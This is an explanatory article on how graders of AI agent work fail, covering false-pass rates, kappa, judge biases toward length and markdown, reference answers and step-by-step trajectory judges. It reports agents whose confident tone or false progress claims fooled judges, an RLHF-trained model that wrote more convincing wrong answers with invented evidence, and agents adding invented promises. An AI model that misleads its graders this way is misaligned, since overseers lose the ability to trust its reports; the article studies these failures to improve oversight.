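# How to review the graders that check consequential AI work

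## What is a grader, and why must its own work be checked?

A grader is a computer program, language model or person that decides whether a piece of AI work passes. Developers grade AI systems before release to find the version that works best, and businesses grade live output to decide whether to send a payment or release a document. Much of this output now comes from agents, which are language models that use software to do things like search records, move money and edit files. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) describes agents running at too large a scale for people to grade every run, so an automatic grader's verdict is often the only one a run receives.

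A grader's verdict can be wrong, and a wrong verdict matters most when the work is consequential, meaning that an error in it is costly, hard to undo or hard for the recipient to notice. A payment to the wrong person is costly and may be hard to recover. An invented legal authority is hard to notice. The ABA Journal, the American Bar Association's magazine, describes a California appeal in which neither counsel nor the trial court had noticed that an AI had invented an authority.

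In an invented example, an online shop gives an agent a customer's request for a $90 refund. The agent must confirm that the order qualifies under the shop's refund policy, pay the money, and write a memo to the accounts department citing the clause that permits the payment. The agent verifies the customer's identity, pays, and sends a confirmation without checking whether the order qualifies. Its memo cites clause 7.4 and explains why it applies, but the policy ends at section 6. The citation is wrong, and so is the payment, even if the customer turns out to deserve the money, because the shop requires the check before any payment. The accounts clerk sees a closed ticket and a clear, well-organised memo that cites a clause.

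### Programs, language models and people

A grader can be a program that compares text, runs tests on code or inspects a database. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, lists speed, low cost and reproducibility among the strengths of such graders. It also distinguishes what an agent says from the outcome. An agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A program can check that, but it checks only the conditions that somebody wrote into it. In the guide's refund example, the program confirms that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed, and that the agent verified the customer's identity, paid no more than $100 and sent a confirmation. The shop's agent would pass all of these checks because none requires an eligibility lookup.

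Published tests have this gap too. One task in τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, requires the agent to look up a flight ticket and refuse a refund if the ticket is non-refundable. The grading program compares the final database with the expected one, and in this task nothing should change. An agent that does nothing therefore passes, and it scores 38% on the airline tasks, according to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025). Programs can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited the 731 public programming tasks in SWE-Bench Pro and estimated that about 30% were broken. Some tests rejected working code because they demanded details that the task description never mentioned, while others covered so little that incomplete fixes passed.

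A judge is a grader that is a language model. It receives the work and a rubric, which is a written set of criteria, and sometimes also the trajectory, which is the full record of the agent's steps, tool calls, tool results and final reply. Judges can grade work that has no single correct form, such as a memo, which a program can hardly grade for clarity or relevance. Anthropic warns that judges' verdicts vary between runs and need calibration against human experts. A judge is also limited by what it receives. It cannot tell from the memo alone whether the agent checked eligibility before paying, or whether the policy has a clause 7.4. If it also receives the trajectory and the policy, it has the evidence but may still overlook it.

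People usually supply the standard for the other two. An expert can open the policy, notice that it stops at section 6 and ask why nobody checked the order, but often does not. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) reports that the company GPTZero audited the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that 53 contained fabricated citations that had passed peer review. The computational linguistics conference ACL found citations to non-existent literature in over 100 papers it had already accepted for 2026. Experts also disagree with each other. Two reviewers who used the same rubric to mark answers to Brazilian university entrance questions for *BLUEX v2* (2026) disagreed on 5.5% of 200 criteria.

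### From a grade to a decision

A gate turns grades into a decision to release, act or block. Anthropic describes gates that require a combined score to reach a threshold, gates that require every grader to pass the work, and hybrids. In the refund case, the same grades can lead to different decisions depending on the gate. Suppose the shop's graders give 1.0 because the payment is on record, 0.95 for the memo's clarity and 0 for the missing eligibility check. The average is 0.65, so a gate that requires an average of at least 0.6 accepts the work, while one that requires every grade to pass blocks it.

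The effect of a failing grade also depends on when the gate runs. If it runs between the agent's decision and the payment, the customer has to wait a while, but if it runs after the payment, the shop learns only that it has money to recover.

### The two-by-two table

Measuring a grader requires a gold label for each case, which is the verdict treated as true. The label comes from a careful human or from how the case was built. Every graded case then falls into one of four cells.

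| | Grader passes it | Grader fails it |
|---|---|---|
| **Work is right** | correct pass | false fail |
| **Work is wrong** | false pass | correct fail |

The false-pass rate is the share of wrong work that the grader accepts, and the false-fail rate is the share of correct work that it rejects. The base rate is the share of all cases that are wrong. Agreement is the share of all cases in which the grader's verdict matches the gold label.

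*Beyond Case Law* (2026) gives the full results for a judge that marked an AI model's answers to legal questions. Out of every 1,000 answers, the judge passed 612 right ones and failed 108, and it passed 9 wrong ones and failed 271. Agreement is 88.3%, and the base rate of wrong answers is 28%. The false-pass rate is 9 out of 280, about 3%, and the false-fail rate is 108 out of 720, or 15%. The paper reports the two errors as 0.9% and 10.8% of all answers. A reader who took those figures for error rates would think the judge better than it is.

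Other denominators cause similar problems. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied stronger tests to SWE-bench Verified, another set of programming tasks, and found that about one in five of the leading agents' code changes that had passed the original tests were wrong. This figure is a share of the accepted changes. The original tests' false-pass rate is the share of wrong changes that they accepted, which could be higher or lower depending on how many wrong changes they caught.

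Studies of judges most often report agreement first, but it can mislead badly. Quinn and colleagues tested graders on 62 τ-bench trajectories, 52 of which were failures. A rule that fails every trajectory without reading it would agree with the gold labels 84% of the time. Across 13 studies that *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collected, the median agreement between judges and medical experts was 83%. Those judges may be far better than a blind rule, but we cannot tell from the 83% without knowing the base rate.

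Cohen's kappa is the usual correction. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* gives the formula as

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

where Po is the observed agreement and Pe the agreement expected by chance, that is, if the grader and the gold labels each kept their own proportion of passes but matched up at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. For the rule that fails everything, Po and Pe are both 52/62, so kappa is 0.

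A working judge can also pass everything. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) had a judge decide whether AI-written explanations described the accompanying code faithfully. It agreed with a human author on 102 of 105 cases, but kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0 because the judge had passed every explanation, including the three that the author had marked as inaccurate. Its false-pass rate in that sample was 100%, although three cases are too few to estimate the rate in a larger one.

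*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) stresses that kappa has a weakness too, because it changes with the base rate, the share of cases that are wrong. If a grader accepts 5% of wrong work and rejects 5% of right work, agreement is 95% whether half the cases are wrong or only 2% are, but kappa falls from 0.90 to about 0.41. It is safer to report the false-pass and false-fail rates separately, with the counts behind them and the base rate, and to measure them on cases that nobody used to tune the grader.

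### What "positive" means

Most papers use the terms "false positive" and "false negative" instead of "false pass" and "false fail", and they differ on which outcome is positive. In *BLUEX v2*, a false positive is a judge accepting an answer that humans rejected. In *HALLMARK*, which tests tools that look for invented citations, it is a tool flagging a genuine citation. *CheckerBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can write programs that scan code for flaws, uses both senses in a single table. When its judge reviews warnings, "positive" means the warning is a false alarm; at the later stages, it means the judge accepts the work.

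| Source | "Positive" means | A false positive is therefore a |
|---|---|---|
| Quinn and colleagues | the run succeeded | false pass |
| *Beyond Case Law* | the answer is correct | false pass |
| *BLUEX v2* | the answer meets the criterion | false pass |
| Kim and colleagues | the citation is invented | false fail |
| *CheckerBench*, warnings | the warning is a false alarm | false fail |
| *CheckerBench*, later stages | the judge accepts the work | false pass |

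Comparing studies requires first converting their results to common terms. In *HALLMARK*, Claude Opus 4.7 had a detection rate of 0.906 and a false-positive rate of 0.154, which means it passed 9.4% of invented citations (its false-pass rate) and rejected 15.4% of genuine ones (its false-fail rate). DeepSeek-V3.2 had a similar false-pass rate, 8.9%, but a false-fail rate of 70.2%.

### Why the two errors cost different amounts

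Quinn and colleagues argue that the false-pass rate should decide whether a judge is fit for use, because a false pass certifies a broken agent for release, whereas a false fail leads to a retry or a discarded sample. They compared a generic rubric with one revised against known outcomes, and false passes fell from 9 to 6 of the 52 failed runs. They describe this as a drop of roughly half, but it is a third, and a difference of three cases could easily be chance. Under both rubrics, the judge also rejected 8 of the 10 successful runs. Each retry uses few resources, but a judge that rejects this much good work will cause many retries.

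In an invented example, the shop handles 1,000 refunds, 100 of them wrong. Each false pass loses $90, and each false fail takes $4 of a clerk's time. A lenient grader with a false-pass rate of 20% and a false-fail rate of 10% passes 20 wrong refunds and holds up 90 right ones, for a total cost of $2,160. A stricter grader with a false-pass rate of 10% and a false-fail rate of 25% passes 10 wrong refunds and holds up 225 right ones, for $1,800. The stricter grader is cheaper even though it agrees with the correct verdict less often, 76.5% of the time against 89%. If a false fail cost $20 instead, the lenient grader would be cheaper, at $3,600 against $5,400. *BLUEX v2* calls slight leniency the preferable bias for a benchmark that ranks models. That may be right for an exam, but it would be expensive for the shop at the original prices.

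Some false fails do much worse than waste a clerk's time. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) audited 606 of a checker's flags and found 284 true hallucinations and 235 errors by the checker itself. A clinic that withheld every flagged answer would keep sound guidance from patients.

Accusations of inventing a source are another case. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv, the main preprint server for physics and computer science, can now suspend authors for a year for submitting unchecked AI output, including references to non-existent papers. Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026) describes how allegations of hallucinated references in a book were enough to bring a professor at Umeå University before Sweden's national research misconduct committee. The professor denied fabrication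 and spoke of ordinary editing mistakes, and the committee dismissed the case.

The machine-learning conference ICLR (2026) designed its reference check with this risk in mind. A program compared the references in each submission with bibliographic databases and a web search, and it raised many false alarms, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title into English. The organisers therefore had at least three people review any paper with a flagged reference before rejecting it, and authors could still appeal.

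## Why can a fluent explanation earn a pass for wrong work?

A grader can judge work by the manner of the text, by its own knowledge or by independent evidence. Manner includes length, layout, tone and apparent care. Knowledge is what an AI judge retained from training or what a person has learned. Independent evidence is anything outside the work that shows whether the work is right, such as a payment record, a policy or the page a memo cites.

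### How a verdict falls back on manner

A grader without the shop's policy cannot check whether the clause 7.4 cited in the refund memo exists. It may know that many policies allow refunds on the grounds the memo describes, but its training doesn't cover how many sections this shop's policy has. It therefore has only the memo to go by, and it passes the memo because the writing is clear and consistent and the clause number looks normal.

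The memo would look exactly the same if clause 7.4 existed. Suppose two shops' agents write identical memos, but only one shop's policy contains the clause. A grader that sees only the memos cannot tell them apart, so it passes each with the same probability p. Its false-pass rate on such memos is p and its false-fail rate is 1 − p. These add up to 100% whatever the prompt, so stricter instructions can lower the false-pass rate only by raising the false-fail rate by the same amount.

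*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a real case in which a user asked an assistant the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and answered that they did not settle the question. A judge given only this answer found nothing wrong in three separate runs. When the judge was also given the passages, it flagged the answer because one passage included a price range per square foot.

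The same researchers ran three judges on 1,100 claims, with and without the source document. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty claims a judge flags and the share of sound claims it leaves alone. Guessing at random would score 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

Knowing the subject can partly help a judge grade correctly. *No Free Labels* (2025) compared judges with financial professionals and found that, without a reference answer, the judges agreed well with the professionals only on questions they could answer correctly themselves. But a judge's knowledge can also mislead it. In one of Kumar and colleagues' tests, a judge rejected 20% of correct answers when it saw only the answer, and 54% when it also saw the question. They suggest that the question led the judge to produce its own answer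 and compare the given answer with it, although the two prompts also differed in wording.

A judge without evidence can be too harsh or too lenient, and its instructions seem to determine which. Kumar and colleagues asked their judges to list errors, and without the source the judges flagged 73–80% of the text in answers that contained no errors. Judges that give an overall rating tend to be too lenient. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges and found that their scores bunched near the top of the scale, because most answers look strong in isolation. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from a group at the National University of Singapore, describes judges that accepted over 96% of correct outputs but also over 75% of wrong ones.

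### Changing the manner and keeping the content

Researchers can isolate the effect of presentation by varying it while keeping correctness fixed. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content and let them declare a tie. In 50 pairs, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other. Another set compared plain prose with markdown, which adds headings and bullet points. Each judge's score is the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other one, so a judge with no preference scores 0.

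| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Claude's apparent preference for brevity amounts to a net difference of six pairs, but four of the five judges strongly preferred markdown. Their preference for markdown does not seem to reflect a real gain in readability. On 30 of the pairs, two people preferred the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while those four judges preferred it 73–97% of the time.

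*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found almost no length preference in 21 judges. On ordinary pairs of chatbot answers, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, including the Llama model and both Gemini models that clearly favoured length in Soumik's test. Both results can be right. Ordinary answers differ in content as well as length, so length could still decide between equally good answers despite the low correlation. Soumik's design is closer to the case that matters here.

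The direction of length bias also varies between models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models, which score answers while another model is in training, on school mathematics problems. A Llama-based reward model picked the correct answer over a wrong one 81.2% of the time when the correct answer was concise, but only 56.2% when it was verbose. DeBERTa, an older and smaller model, showed the opposite pattern, with 49.5% when the correct answer was concise and 83.7% when it was verbose. A general warning against long answers would not fix this, because it would make the Llama-based model worse.

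In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), the longer of two news summaries won about 74% of decided pairs. After the researchers had the summaries rewritten to a fixed length, the slightly longer one won about 57%. Some of the original preference may have been deserved, since a longer summary can hold more information. Repeated sentences add no information, but when KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, appended them to good answers, a small Qwen judge preferred the padded version in 3 of 40 verdicts in English (7.5%) and 10 of 40 in Hindi (25%). With so few verdicts, the gap between the languages is only suggestive. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, found that LLM judges that rate search results for relevance are also sensitive to a passage's length and surface wording.

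Such experiments can go wrong. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) reports a test set in which a software setting cut some invented answers to a few words. This fault alone produced a 32-point gap between Turkish and English that looked like a robust finding. Anyone who runs this kind of test should read a sample of the altered texts first.

An agent's tone measurably affects how judges grade it. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) first ran two web-browsing agents on 50 tasks, one told to report problems plainly and the other told to sound confident and play problems down. Both succeeded about equally often, but two judges overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 19.6 and 22.9 percentage points. An agent's tone might also change what it does, so the researchers then rewrote only the stated reasoning in 800 finished trajectories, leaving every action and screenshot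 unchanged. More confident wording raised the false-pass rate by 5–10 points. False claims of progress raised it by 20–30 points for GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V.

In one of these trajectories, the agent had to book a stay from March 30 but clicked March 31. The judge caught the wrong date and failed the trajectory. When the agent's reasoning was rewritten to say that it had selected March 30, the judge passed the same clicks. The judge had the evidence both times, so giving a grader the evidence does not guarantee that it will use it. Graders that never receive the actions are even less likely to catch such an error.

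The evidence on self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own model's writing, is less clear. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites earlier findings that judges recognise and favour their own output, and later work linking this preference to how familiar a text is to the judge. If so, self-preference is a response to how an answer is written. Soumik had judges choose between answers from Gemini and Claude models and found that they did not consistently prefer their own family's answers. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) found no significant self-preference among judges that had reference answers, which fits the idea that how an answer is written matters less when a judge has something to check it against.

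### What a reference answer changes

A reference answer is a known correct answer given to the grader along with the work. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) tested how LLM judges grade without one. They first measured each judge's knowledge of the task, then had it grade answers with and without the reference, and also varied the reference's position in the prompt. Across three languages, judges without a reference tended to accept incorrect answers. Adding the reference reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings. On a subset that people had also graded, the reversals generally agreed with the human verdicts.

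The 85% is the largest change in any setting, so it should not be read as a typical false-pass rate. A more useful check, before using a judge without references, is to grade a sample with and without them and see how many verdicts change. *ContextRL* (2026) found a similar pattern in 30,000 wrong answers that a grader had confidently accepted. Graders recognised more of these answers as wrong when they received more reference information.

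A reference answer works best when a question has only one right answer. On short factual questions, Kumar and colleagues' judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.645 without the source material or the reference answer, 0.852 with the source material and 0.919 with the reference answer. Part of that last gain is mechanical, because a correct answer repeats the reference.

News summaries gave the opposite result. An article has many acceptable summaries, and a person's summary is only one of them.

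| What the judge received with the summary | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.565 | 80% |
| a human reference summary | 0.552 | 85% |
| the article | 0.769 | 31% |
| the article and the reference summary | 0.618 | 70% |

The judge appears to have flagged true sentences because the reference summary left them out. Giving the judge the reference along with the article removed most of the benefit of the article, perhaps because two short summaries are easier to compare than a summary and a long article. These results come from a single judge and one set of summaries, although two repeat runs gave almost the same scores. For the refund memo, they suggest giving the grader the policy and the order record. A model memo from another case could make the grader reject correct memos that are worded differently.

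### People fall back on manner too

A person may have the evidence but no time to read it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method that rewards a model for answers people are likely to approve. A model answered questions about long passages and argued for each answer. Thirty-five paid evaluators had the passage in front of them but only three minutes per question to decide which of two answers was correct.

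Training barely changed how often the model was right, but it made the wrong answers more convincing. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the evaluators' false-pass rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. With a second reward model, it rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. In a programming version, ten students had ten minutes to check each program and could run their own tests. Their false-pass rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. They spent slightly more time on the trained model's programs, so carelessness does not explain the increase.

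Some of the persuasion came from invented quotations and statistics. In one case, the trained model defended a wrong answer about academic publishing with figures on economic returns, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The untrained model also invented evidence, but people found it less convincing and sometimes irrelevant. This is the closest evidence here on added references, but it does not measure how much a reference adds to an otherwise unchanged answer, since the arguments differed in other ways too.

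Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later inspected the code and reported serious problems in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right, whether or not the answers were correct. The software also cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. When they restored the full text and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study.

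*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argue that shortened inputs are common in practice, and that a reward model without the passage imitates people who have no time to check long documents. The critique is convincing against the main claim, that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead, because the experiment removed most of the reward for being right. But the flaws affect how the model came to write persuasively, and don't change the finding that evaluators accepted more of its wrong answers. Nobody has retested that finding.

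*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related result but is not a replication. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating, but empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and misleading half-truths all became more frequent on a benchmark of sales conversations.

People judge answers much better when they have usable evidence. In *Beyond Case Law*, two authors marked answers to legal questions with the official answer and the relevant documents beside them. They agreed closely (kappa 0.88), and the task did not require specialised legal expertise.

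### Remedies that add opinions

A stronger judge's extra knowledge helps when the answer can be worked out from the question. Norman and colleagues tested judges on JudgeBench, which has problems in areas such as mathematics and coding with objectively correct answers. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.875, and Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.283. On MT-Bench, where the labels are people's preferences between chatbot answers, the same two judges scored almost the same, at 0.489 and 0.465.

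A stronger judge helps much less when the missing fact is in a document it wasn't given. Kumar and colleagues' three judges differed in price by a factor of 10 to 17, yet the best judge without the source scored far below the worst judge with it. Newer models will have more knowledge, but they still won't have the contents of a private refund policy unless someone provides it.

Asking the judge to reason before it gives a verdict has mixed results. In Soumik's tests, it raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences by 7.3 percentage points. In *L2-Bench* (2026), which covers language-teaching tasks, a prompt that asked for reasoning first ranked below one that asked for a verdict directly. Reasoning can help a judge compare an agent's claim with a screenshot it already has, but if the screenshot is missing, reasoning may only produce a longer justification for the same guess.

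Voting reduces the amount of wrong work that gets passed when judges make errors independently and each catches more than half of the wrong work. If each of three judges passes 20% of wrong work and their errors are unrelated, a majority passes about 10%. If they all make the same errors, a majority still passes 20%. If each passes 75% and their errors are unrelated, a majority passes even more, about 84%.

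Judges' errors are often related. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared three judges with a decision model, a cheaper kind of grader. On 84 cases where the decision model was confidently wrong, the three judges' median verdict was the same wrong answer 73 times. The sample includes only cases that one grader had already failed, so this figure overstates how often a panel is wrong in general. But it shows that agreement between graders is weak evidence on hard cases. AICET likewise found that majority voting helped only marginally, and proposed letting a minority of judges veto a pass. A veto catches more wrong work but also rejects more correct work.

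In *Gaming the Judge*, increasing the votes from 4 to 32 cut the effect of a confident tone on GPT-4o by about a third, but cut the effect of false progress claims by only about a tenth. More votes average out a judge's random variation, but they do not help much if the judge accepts the false claim nearly every time.

### Remedies that add evidence

A source document, a record of the outcome or a reference answer can add evidence if it bears on the particular case. In a test by Kumar and colleagues, a judge made 12.4 false complaints per error-free answer with no document, 7.5 with the right document and 20.9 with a document of similar length from another case.

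The grader may not need the full source text. In the same study, a judge that saw only the three source sentences nearest each claim, about 11% of the source, found 98% as many errors as it did with the full text, but made slightly more false complaints. Numbering the source sentences and requiring the judge to cite one for each complaint reduced false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, with hardly any increase in missed errors.

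For the refund memo, this means giving the judge the policy passage the memo relies on and requiring it to identify the sentence that permits the payment. A program should first confirm that the cited clause exists, because a search for the nearest text returns something even when the clause is invented.

Voting becomes more useful once the judges have evidence. In *Reference-Guided Verdict*, three judges were given reference answers, and their combined verdicts agreed with human markers at a kappa of 0.79. With the references, the judges were comparing two texts, which is easier than guessing what a missing text contains, and they could correct each other's lapses.

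### Is a clear explanation a sign of good work?

How well work is explained arguably deserves some weight. Someone who understands a refund policy can usually explain a refund well, and a confused memo often reflects a confused decision. Experiments partly support this. When Soumik cut answers short, so that the longer one really was more complete, each of the five judges preferred the complete answer in 88–100% of cases. When *Gaming the Judge* removed agents' original reasoning from the trajectories, judges recognised fewer of the true successes, by up to 13 percentage points for o4-mini, because the explanations had helped them understand what the actions were for.

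The more often wrong work comes with a good explanation, the less a good explanation should count. Suppose 10% of refund memos are wrong and 90% of the right ones read well. If only 30% of the wrong ones read well, a memo that reads well has a 3.6% chance of being wrong, so good writing is informative. If 85% of the wrong ones read well, the chance is 9.5%, barely below the original 10%, so the grader learns almost nothing from the writing.

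Language models raise the share of well-written wrong work because they can write fluently about things they have got wrong. Training for approval can raise it further. Before RLHF, Wen and colleagues' model often argued for wrong answers inconsistently, such as by starting to defend one answer and ending with another. After training, its wrong arguments were more consistent, so inconsistency was much less useful to evaluators as a sign of error. Repeatedly tuning prompts against a lenient grader can have a similar effect.

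The kind of error also matters. Close reading can find an arithmetic slip or a contradiction because it is visible in the text. Kumar and colleagues sorted 49 types of error by where the evidence for them lies. Giving the judge the source raised the share of errors it found by 21 percentage points on average when the evidence was entirely outside the text, and lowered it by 10 points when the evidence was entirely inside. Two sets of translations account for some of this difference, but the pattern held without them. A clear memo helps the grader see which clause the agent relied on, but the grader still has to open the policy to check whether the clause is there.

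## How do graders miss wrong actions?

The shop's agent paid $90 without checking whether the order qualified, then sent a good confirmation message. A grader can miss an error like this because its input doesn't include the action, its rubric doesn't cover the error, or its finding never reaches the gate. Each failure needs a different fix. A stronger judge still can't find a step that is missing from its input, and a better rubric doesn't help if the gate doesn't use the scores.

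### A refund desk with planted faults

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk to measure what judges miss when they read only an agent's reply. The agent has seven tools for identifying the customer, looking up the order, reading the refund policy, checking eligibility, paying a refund, escalating the case and replying. The written procedure requires an eligibility check before any payment, but the refund tool does not enforce this. Like a real payment system, it will refund an order that nobody checked.

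A fixed script handles every request correctly, which gives 100 clean trajectories. Some requests deserve a full refund and some a refund minus a restocking fee. The agent must escalate the rest, for instance because the refund window has closed or the order belongs to someone else. To plant a fault, a program changes one step of a clean trajectory and replays it, so the later tool results are genuine. It plants six types of fault, 50 of each, for a total of 400 trajectories.

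Mohammadi compared five graders. The first and simplest is a program with eight rules, one of which forbids a refund without a passed eligibility check. The second, a reply-only judge, is the 14-billion-parameter version of the model Qwen2.5, which reads only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. The third, a step-checking judge, is the same model given the whole trajectory and instructed to check each step against the procedure. The fourth takes a majority vote over three runs of the step-checking judge, and the fifth gives the step-checking prompt to a smaller Llama model.

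| Planted fault | Right payment or escalation in the end? | Reply-only judge flags | Step-checking judge flags | Eight rules flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | yes | 34% | 100% | 0% |
| Requests the policy for an invented product code | yes | 34% | 100% | 100% |
| Pays without the eligibility check | in half the cases | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Pays more than the check authorised | no | 76% | 100% | 100% |
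| Stops before paying or escalating | no | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | yes | 50% | 18% | 0% |
| None (clean runs) | yes | 33% | 0% | 0% |

### Recall without detection

A grader's recall is the share of faults that it flags. The reply-only judge had a recall of 34% to 76% on the four faults at the top of the table, and none of it was detection. Those faults leave the reply unchanged, so the judge received exactly the same text for the faulty run as for its clean twin, the correct run from which the program had made it. Mohammadi therefore recommends reporting paired discrimination:

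paired discrimination = flag rate on the faults − flag rate on their clean twins

Paired discrimination is 1 minus the false-pass and false-fail rates. A grader scores +1 if it flags every fault and no clean twin, and 0 if it flags both equally often, however high its recall. The score is therefore 0 for the two identical refund memos discussed earlier. The reply-only judge also scored 0 on all four faults. In all 151 of these pairs with both runs in the test set, it gave both runs the same verdict.

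The mix of requests explains why recall varied so much between faults that the judge could not see. Among clean runs, the judge flagged 13 of 17 full refunds and 10 of 17 refunds with a restocking fee, but none of the 50 escalations for a closed window, a non-refundable item or the wrong customer. The program can plant a skipped check or a wrong amount only where a refund is due, so the judge flagged many of these runs without detecting the fault. The recall figures alone would wrongly suggest that this judge was good at catching wrong payments.

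Two months later, Mohammadi ran the same model and prompt on a newer version of the software that serves the model. Recall on the four faults fell to between 20% and 26%, and paired discrimination was still zero.

Sorting the faults by seriousness does not solve the problem, because the flag rates before pairing make the reply-only judge look better at catching serious faults than it is. It flagged 84% of the faults that led to a wrong payment or escalation and 45% of the others. After pairing, these figures shrink to +0.39 and +0.05, and both come entirely from the two faults that change the reply.

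The smaller Llama judge was more extreme, flagging 397 of the 400 trajectories, including every clean one. Its recall was 99%. Its F1, a common score that combines recall with the share of flags that are right, was a respectable 0.85 because three quarters of the test set was faulty, even though its paired discrimination was about zero.

### What the step-checking judge catches and misses

The step-checking judge flagged all 200 faults that leave the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs. A hundred clean runs are too few to show that it never rejects good work, since the true false-fail rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real cases were faulty, only 55% of the judge's flags would be correct.

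This judge differs from the reply-only judge in both what it reads and how it is instructed, so Mohammadi tested the two differences separately. When the model was told to check each step but was shown only the reply, it again could not tell faulty runs from clean ones. When it was shown every step but told to judge only the reply, it reached +0.69 on the same faults. It caught all 100 payments that were unchecked or too large, but only 32 of the 50 invented product codes and 6 of the 50 wrong tools. The judge therefore needs to see the steps to catch any of these faults, and telling it to check them helps it catch the less blatant ones.

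The step-checking judge is weak at checking the reply itself. It flagged only 9 of the 50 invented promises, and 8 of those 9 were the same sentence, which offered a €10 voucher as an apology. The other three invented sentences appeared in 42 trajectories, and the judge flagged only one of them. One reply ended by telling the customer that the agent had also cancelled a subscription, although no tool result mentioned a subscription. The judge went through all six steps, found each of them correct and passed the trajectory with a stated confidence of 0.92. In at least 11 of its 41 misses, the judge mentioned the invented sentence in its explanation and accepted it.

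Taking a majority vote of three grader runs tripled the cost and did not help, because in 32 of the 42 cases where the vote missed an invented promise, all three runs had passed the trajectory.

Mohammadi also had the Qwen model run the support desk for 60 requests. The rules and a check of the outcome found 13 faulty runs, and in all of them the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge caught only 6 of the 13, although it had caught 44 of 50 planted early stops in the same round of tests. In the planted stops the agent says it is still looking into the matter, while in the seven runs the judge missed, the agent had looked up the order and then sent an answer that read like a resolution. The reply-only judge caught 11 of the 13 but also flagged 18 of the 47 runs the rules had passed.

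So planted faults can be easier to catch than an agent's own. The study also used one simulated desk, two small models and four invented sentences. When a wrong action leaves the reply unchanged, a grader that reads only the request and the reply can't detect it, however strong the model. But a larger model might well do better on the promises.

### A rubric with no place for the error

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a judge that could see the conversation and often described the fault in writing. The researchers work at Lumivate and tested its food and drink ordering agent for a Singapore coffee brand. A program generated test conversations of five to nine customer messages, the judge graded them, and people read the full transcripts and tool calls. In one batch, people found 9 recurring problems and the automatic checks caught 2. In a batch of 100 conversations,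 people confirmed 23 defects and the checks caught none.

The judge's rubric had three categories: the customer's intent, brand voice and personalisation. Across all batches, people identified 30 recurring problems, and the rubric had no category for half of them. These concerned the state of the cart, the confirmation step, recovery from a misunderstanding, or safety. In one test conversation, the customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. A safe agent would check the cart for dairy before confirming. The judge filed this kind of case under brand voice.

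The judge could also write a free-text note about a suspected bug. In a separate set of 220 conversations, it wrote 125 such notes, and 114 of them described a problem with the cart or the confirmation step. It scored 113 of those 114 under brand voice. The judge often detected a mishandled order, but the rubric led it to give a low score for tone. A developer who looked only at the scores would have tried to fix the agent's tone.

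The judge's accuracy is less certain. The 114 notes come from different conversations than the 23 missed defects, a keyword search sorted them by subject, and nobody compared each note with a human verdict. When two people independently read a sample of 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 (19%) and the other in 9 (11%). The judge had written a note on 57% of its conversations. People miss defects too, and the samples may differ, but the gap suggests that many of the notes were false alarms.

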